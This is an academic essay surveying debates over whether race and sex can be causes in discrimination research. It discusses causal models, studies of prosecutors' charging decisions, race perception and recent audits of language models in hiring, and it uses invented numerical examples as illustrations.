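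In his 2018 paper, Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" as the experimenter. She makes one delicate change and lets everything affected by it respond "in the same way that they responded in the past". He compares this with research on smoking. Governments can ban cigarette advertising, but they can't simply stop people from smoking. Researchers still want to know what smoking does to the body, not just what an advertising ban would do.

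This is a good answer to people who say that sex and race cannot be causes because no experimenter can change them, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explicitly say that practical difficulty is not their objection. They argue that changing one part of a socially constituted thing turns it into something else, so nobody can assume it will keep having the same effects. They compare this to a water molecule losing a hydrogen atom and becoming a hydroxide ion. If they are right, Pearl's clause about responding as in the past assumes what is in dispute.

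Whether they are right depends on the size of the change. Changing the sex on one application form does not alter anyone's idea of men, women or mathematics, just as a glass of water still holds water if one molecule loses an atom. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede this about individuals. They describe Clara, a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and has not been to Mass since she was six, and agree that a researcher could tell a decision-maker about a Catholic like her and observe the response. But they say that causal diagrams should describe general relations between categories, and that at this level the Pope remains part of Catholicism whatever Clara thinks.

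The argument is weakest here. Complaints of discrimination are usually about how someone treated particular people in society as it is. To assess them, an analyst only needs g to stay the same when one form changes, which it does. Modularity is in doubt only for changes big enough to alter what sex means, such as men and women coming to choose the same subjects.

The objection that still holds is about interpretation. A committee may regard a woman who applies to study mathematics as an unusual woman. Comparing her with a male applicant will then not show how the committee sees women in general, or the effect of sex free of its associations. This is a good reason not to treat the direct effect as the whole of sex discrimination, but it has little to do with modularity.

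### Race as a summary of other features

Milan Mossé, Kara Schechtman, Frederick Eberhardt and Thomas Icard try to show that race can be a cause even if it consists of social features. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, they trace the problem to the assumption that race and the features that make it up belong in one model, which they call the Single-Level Assumption. In such a model, nobody could change race while holding those features fixed, just as nobody can change a basketball team's score while holding every player's points fixed. But the team's score can still cause the coach to lose her job.

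So Mossé and his colleagues use two models. The lower-level one contains the features, with arrows to the decision. The higher-level one contains race and the decision. An alignment between them defines which combinations of features count as which race. The models must also satisfy causal consistency, which means changing race in the higher-level model gives the same result as making the matching changes in the lower-level one.

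An invented employer shows how this works. Suppose that only two features of a résumé matter, and that the callback rates are:

| | Mostly Black school | Mostly white school |
|---|---|---|
| Black-sounding name | 6% | 8% |
| White-sounding name | 9% | 10% |

Suppose that, under the alignment, applicants count as Black if their name and school are both typical of Black applicants, and as white if both are typical of white applicants. Changing an applicant's race from Black to white then raises the callback rate by four percentage points, from 6% to 10%. This calculation does not require holding name and school fixed while changing race, because they do not appear in the higher model.

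Suppose instead that the alignment uses only the name and ignores the school. "Black" now covers applicants with a 6% chance and applicants with an 8% chance, so making an applicant Black has no single result and consistency fails. Total cholesterol has the same problem in medicine. It combines one kind of cholesterol linked to more heart disease with another linked to less, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises. An analyst can repair the employer's model by bringing the school back as a separate variable. The effect of race is then three percentage points for applicants from mostly Black schools and two for the others.

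Mossé and his colleagues can therefore accept that social patterns are part of what race or sex is, but still reject the argument's fifth step, which claims that this violates modularity. They also distinguish small experiments from sweeping changes in social meaning, which matches the difference between changing one application form and changing society.

Their proposal refutes the general claim that a socially constructed category cannot be a cause, but it leaves open how much the invented employer discriminates. The answer is either four points or less, depending on whether attending a mostly Black school is part of being Black. Mossé and his colleagues agree that choosing an alignment involves moral judgment. Neither the 2020 paper nor causal abstraction provides a test for what counts as part of being Black, though causal abstraction does require researchers to state which answer they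 are using.

The philosopher Alexander Tolbert is more cautious. In a 2024 paper listed on PhilPeople, he argues that it is reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for causal inference. One condition is positivity, which requires each racial group to include people in comparable circumstances. If a city has no white residents as poor as its poorest Black residents, researchers cannot use its records to learn what difference race makes at that level of income. This doesn't show that race has no effects, and audit studies avoid much of the problem because the researchers write the résumés they compare. In a 2025 paper, also on PhilPeople, Tolbert argues that fair algorithms require causal methods.

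### Causal fairness since the critique

Some researchers still draw race as a separate point in causal diagrams. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its diagram has an arrow from birthplace to race, for which the paper suggests historical segregation as the reason, and another from race to prior criminal record. On a constructivist view, segregation helps make race what it is, so it is unclear what the arrow from birthplace to race could mean.

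*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, comes closer to the critics' view. It rejects the usual practice of switching an applicant's race while keeping the zip code, because the result may be a kind of person who hardly exists. Instead it matches each applicant with someone from another group who is similar in the financial features that should determine creditworthiness, and does not claim the comparison is causal. These pairs are more realistic, but deciding which features should count is a moral judgment. If past discrimination left Black applicants with less savings, matching on savings treats the shortfall as a fair reason to refuse them.

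The most direct answer comes from political science. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that critics such as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, like many of the researchers they criticise, wrongly assume that an effect of race must hold all else equal. He also defines effects that let other features differ as they do between racial groups. In the invented callback example, suppose that 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants went to mostly Black schools.

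- All else equal, with the same weight on each kind of school: 0.5 × (9 − 6) + 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 2.5 points
- Each group with its own mix of schools: (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 10) − (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8) = 3.4 points

Both figures are causal effects, and one experiment that assigned names and schools at random could estimate both. The choice between them can change a finding. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits were held equal, but did show one when those traits varied with ethnicity.

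Leavitt's approach works because he takes a person's race to depend on actual or presumed descent, which can stay fixed while schools and neighbourhoods vary. He points out that a white man arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is still white, though the case may surprise a prosecutor. A constructivist can correctly reply that descent matters only because of social practices, but the comparison is still possible.

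The wider effect is not necessarily a better measure of discrimination. If a study of police use of force let weapon carrying vary by race, it would count as discrimination some responses that most people think reasonable. Leavitt therefore allows mixed effects, in which a researcher holds weapon carrying equal but lets dress and neighbourhood vary. To choose which factors to hold equal, the researcher has to decide what officers may fairly respond to, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that this was the original question.

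## What can studies of race perception show about discrimination?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's second joint paper, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, is about the version of the causal test that most researchers now use, in which the cause is a decision-maker's perception of someone's race. This time they accept the causal definition of discrimination for the sake of argument and ask what it means, though they repeat in a footnote that they think it is wrong. They argue that every empirical test of discrimination depends on the two things Kohler-Hausmann had already asked for in 2019, a theory of what race is and a moral theory of fair treatment, and that researchers rarely state either. They say they do not consider such tests impossible or misguided.

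Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to file charges. Let Y be 1 if the prosecutor files charges and 0 if not. D is the race the prosecutor perceives (b for Black, w for white), and X is everything else in the file, such as the number of prior arrests. The standard quantity is

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

The first term is the decision the prosecutor would make on a file with contents x after taking the arrestee to be Black. The second is the decision on the same file after taking the arrestee to be white. Statisticians call these decisions potential outcomes. E means the average difference between them over many files. If prosecutors would bring charges on 60 of 100 files in the first case and 55 in the second, the effect is five percentage points.

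Researchers usually describe this number both as the effect of perceiving race and as disparate treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the two can differ. They quote a 2023 article in which Joshua Grossman, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel explain that researchers adjust for many factors, hoping to attribute what remains to race "as opposed to other dimensions, such as criminal record or socioeconomic status". But studies of names suggest that people who see a Black-sounding name also form beliefs about the person's class and criminal record. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, an analyst who removes their influence removes part of the effect. There may be a good reason to do so, but it will be a moral one, for example that people with the same record deserve the same treatment.

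A defender of these studies can answer that how race affects a decision when the prosecutor has to guess at the defendant's record is a different question from how it affects the decision when the prosecutor can see the record. Both are worth asking, as long as the researcher says which one the study answers.

### Thin and thick perception

On a thin view of race perception, a prosecutor who perceives that someone is Black registers only skin colour or ancestry. On a thick view, the prosecutor also understands the rest of the case file through expectations, stereotypes and associations.

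Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the difference with an invented society that divides people into witches and muggles. Its members recognise witches by pointed hats and warts, although officially a witch is anyone who weighs less than a duck. An anthropologist called Ursula shows people a woman who mutters and waves a small stick, sometimes with the hat and warts and sometimes without, and records whether they scream. On the thin view, the two audiences see the same behaviour and differ only in what they believe about the woman's weight. On the thick view, one audience sees a witch casting a spell, and the other sees a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. Ursula can investigate which view is right without believing in witches, just as researchers can study how people perceive race without believing that races are biological groups.

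On race, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann draw on social psychology and critical race theory, a tradition in legal scholarship that treats race as a product of unequal power. They cite a 1996 article by Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard for the finding that people are more likely to see a push as violent when they think the person pushing is Black. Jonathan Freeman and colleagues found in 2011 that people were more likely to categorise someone in high-status clothing as white. Work by Jennifer Eberhardt and colleagues in 2004 suggests that a racial group can bring a concept to mind, and vice versa.

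This evidence makes purely thin perception hard to believe in. But the finding about the push depends on varying race while keeping the behaviour the same, so a constructivist also has reason to value such comparisons.

To express the thick view, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann rewrite the standard quantity:

E[Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)]

DX is a single label, not D multiplied by X. It stands for the record seen as a Black or a white person's record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave out the comma because they think the prosecutor never perceives a race and, separately, a record that could belong to anyone. They compare this to reading the word "effect", which nobody does by combining the effect of "e" with the effect of "ffect". For the same reason, they reject the statistical term "interaction", which suggests two separate influences that combine.

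The new notation does not change any estimate. If a researcher gave prosecutors files that differed only in the stated race, both formulas would describe the same experiment and give the same number. The old formula also allowed a prior arrest to mean different things for the two groups, since Y can depend on D and X together in any way. The new notation serves as a warning not to assume that two files with the same contents are alike in every respect except race.

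### One prior arrest

Suppose a prosecutor expects a white arrestee to have one prior arrest and a Black arrestee to have three. The prosecutor then reads a file for each, and both files show one prior arrest. The white arrestee has as many arrests as the prosecutor expected, but the Black arrestee has two fewer. A researcher could make both files match the prosecutor's expectations by giving the Black arrestee three arrests, but then the files would show different numbers of arrests.

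Suppose also that prosecutors charge arrestees at these invented rates:

| Perceived race | One prior arrest | Three prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 60% |
| Black | 44% | 50% |

- Equal in number, with one arrest each: 44 − 50 = −6 points
- Equal against expectation, with three arrests for the Black arrestee and one for the white: 50 − 50 = 0 points

Prosecutors are harder on white arrestees by the first comparison but treat the two groups alike by the second. Someone who thinks prosecutors should go by the recorded number will prefer the first comparison, while someone who thinks they should allow for the heavier policing of Black people will prefer the second.

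Facts can narrow the choice. If police make an arrest for one in six offences by white people and one in two by Black people, then one arrest of a white person and three of a Black person each reflect six offences. Anyone who thinks charges should depend on past conduct then has a reason to prefer the second comparison. But policing figures can't show that charges should depend on past conduct.

The same problem arises with other details. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine telling prosecutors that a Black person and a white person were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The location is then the same, but the white person's presence there is surprising.

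### Charging decisions in one county

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test their argument on *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020), which they chose because it is clear and typical. Gaebler and colleagues wanted to know whether prosecutors in a large American county discriminated, even if the police had already discriminated in deciding whom to arrest. They imagined an experiment in which someone changes the race stated in an incident report before the prosecutor reads it. The arrest comes before that change, so they could treat it as background.

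They analysed existing records rather than running the experiment. The data covered 25,918 felony arrests from 2013 to 2019, 14,686 of Black people and 11,232 of non-Hispanic white people. Prosecutors filed charges in 51% of the cases with a Black arrestee and 50% of the cases with a white arrestee. The researchers then adjusted for criminal history, the alleged offences, the place and time of the incident, whether it involved a weapon or a gang, and other details. They estimated that perceiving the arrestee as Black lowered the probability of charges by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1.8-point decrease to a 0.2-point increase. They concluded that perceived race had a limited effect on charging in that county.

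This conclusion assumes that, among cases with the same recorded details, nothing else that matters to prosecutors differs by race. The data left out some of what prosecutors see, such as forensic evidence, so the researchers calculated how much a missing factor could change the estimate. A factor as informative as criminal history could not reverse its sign, but one as informative as the alleged offences could. In an extreme case, the true effect could exceed 13 points. The researchers call their results "moderately robust". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report them as saying that the risk is slight, which is more reassuring than the analysis.

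Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first dispute the claim that the estimate captures discrimination by prosecutors and leaves out the cumulative effects of earlier discrimination. They argue that this separation needs a thin view of race perception. Prosecutors' ideas about Black people come partly from a long history of unequal stops and arrests, so earlier discrimination is part of what prosecutors perceive. They also object that the study treats prior arrests and other details as confounders, as if statistics alone could show that they should be held equal. On the thick view, choosing what to hold equal is a moral judgment about which similarities entitle people to the same treatment.

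Gaebler and colleagues' best reply is that their aim was narrow. Their imagined experiment changes a word in a report, and everything the word brings to a prosecutor's mind counts towards the effect. If a prosecutor reads "Black", assumes the arrestee is a habitual offender and files charges for that reason, the effect would include that decision, wherever the assumption came from. The estimate leaves out the effect of earlier decisions on who was arrested and what went into the file. So they can accept the thick view and still distinguish what the police did from what the prosecutors did. This seems to answer the first criticism.

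They also say that similar charging rates do not make the decisions fair in a broader sense. Prosecutors charged 748 of the 1,637 drug possession cases in the data, at nearly identical rates for Black and white arrestees. But 62% of the people charged were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's population. The researchers say this could be an unjustified disparate impact if prosecuting drug crimes does not serve the community's goals.

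The second criticism still has some force. A small average effect indicates little discrimination only if files with the same contents deserve the same decision. Gaebler and colleagues do not quite hide this assumption, since they say they are measuring disparate treatment as people commonly understand it, but they do not defend it. They also acknowledge that police reports may be inaccurate and discriminatory. If officers exaggerate what Black suspects did, a prosecutor who believes every report will treat identical files the same way and still charge Black people for things they did not do.

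### Higher charging rates for white arrestees

In another footnote, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mention a finding from Kohler-Hausmann's 2022 article on minor offences. Among people arrested for misdemeanors, prosecutors charged white arrestees more often than Black arrestees who had the same charges, number of prior arrests and other similar details. The standard account would count this as discrimination against white people.

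Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that nobody can decide whether it is without a view about how prosecutors should respond to the social meaning of race. If prosecutors may fairly give less weight to a prior arrest when they know that police arrest Black people more readily, the difference is not discriminatory. (When the paper makes this point, it refers to a lower charging rate for white arrestees. That seems to be a slip, because the example under discussion has a higher one.)

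Another, more ordinary explanation may be that police arrest Black people on weaker evidence. Prosecutors who drop weak cases would then charge white arrestees at a higher rate, even without considering race. In that case, the study is missing information about how strong the evidence was, which better records could supply.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar complaint about the Harvard admissions case, in which the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action. The plaintiffs' expert, Peter Arcidiacono, and Harvard's expert, David Card, both wrote of racial "tips" and "penalties" without explaining why their baseline was fair. For instance, a penalty measured among applicants with equal grades and test scores is unfair only if applicants with equal grades and scores deserve an equal chance of admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann put off discussing the details of the two analyses, so they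 give no reason to prefer either expert. They also suggest, without arguing for it at length, that non-discrimination sometimes requires race to make a difference. This is a much stronger claim than saying that researchers should state their assumptions.

### Other defences of these experiments

Weinberger had defended audit studies before the 2024 paper appeared, but he too has doubts about treating perception as the cause. Greiner and Rubin's approach requires researchers to say who made the decision and when that person first perceived the applicant's race. Weinberger points out, however, that a difference in callbacks can be evidence of discrimination whether one person or a whole committee read the résumés. He also discusses a study that compared traffic stops by day and by night, without changing what race any driver appeared to be. If officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark,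 a larger racial disparity in daylight suggests that they act on race when they can see it.

His alternative, which treats names and similar cues as signals of race, is awkward because it fits the view that a white applicant has not suffered racial discrimination if an employer rejects him after mistaking him for Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes, who argue instead that the wrong lies in responding to the social meaning of race, whoever the victim is.

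Weinberger comes closest to the problem of thick perception when he discusses a restaging of a 2016 presidential debate. A man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. This does not show that voters were fair to Clinton, because people interpret a smile differently in a man. The actor could smile less, but then other gestures would need changing too, and it is hard to say which changes would be enough. Weinberger concludes that causal tests stop making sense when the list of signals is open-ended, but work well for a résumé, where a name can be the only signal. An arrest file seems to fall in between, because it may state the arrestee's race in one word, but the neighbourhood and the charges can also suggest race.

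Butler and Homola defend the résumé case in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*. They used public records and an audit study with many names to test whether people respond to the race a name suggests or to something else about it. A thick theorist would question this distinction. If people associate a name with poverty because they associate it with Black people, poverty may be part of what they perceive as race.

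The economist Evan Rose accepts much of the constructivist view and tries to make it measurable. In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (2022), he argues that adjusting for other traits can weaken the racial contrast. An employer may perceive less social difference between an Emily and a Latisha who both graduated from Harvard with top honours in mathematics than between an Emily and a Latisha known only by name. In American survey data, adjusting for education, region and test scores shrank the wage gap between Black and white workers, but it also shrank the differences in their skin shade and in how likely listeners were to identify their speech as a Black person's. If speech determines how employers see a worker's race, the reduction in the wage gap should be 40% smaller, because the adjustment also weakened the racial contrast.

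Rose therefore recommends measuring how strongly people perceive a racial difference in each comparison. That would give researchers a practical way to study thick perception, which the joint paper mostly leaves for later. But he agrees with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that researchers also need moral or institutional assumptions about what decision-makers are allowed to consider.

### Swapping names for a language model

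Researchers now run the résumé experiment on language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles each, based on real job postings. The profiles in a pair differed only in the applicant's name, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, choosing the white-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a preference for Black-sounding names, which reached 3.01 points in one small model.

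Even newer models may show smaller differences. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five of them on hiring, lending and medical triage. They found no reliable difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's paper is about human decision-makers, so applying its argument to these audits extends it. Language models remove one of the usual obstacles, because a researcher can give a model the same application under both names and compare the answers. But the audit cannot settle whether a preference is fair. Gao and colleagues hold that a preference for either group violates equal treatment, while someone who thinks that a Black applicant with the same degree has probably overcome more to get it might consider a small preference for that applicant fair.

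The argument about cues carries over more directly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that a ticked box, a written description and a face may each bring different ideas about race to mind, although researchers call all of them perceptions of race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found something similar in language models. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, and signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The size of the difference between the answers for Black and white users depended on the cue, and so did its direction when GPT-5.2 gave legal advice.

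Names also signal more than race. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that the names in their tests conveyed social class as well, and they caution that any disparity is a response to everything a name conveys. On a thin view of race perception, class is a confounder, and a better audit would use names that do not suggest it. On a thick view, class may be part of what people perceive when they perceive race, and removing it would change what the audit measures.
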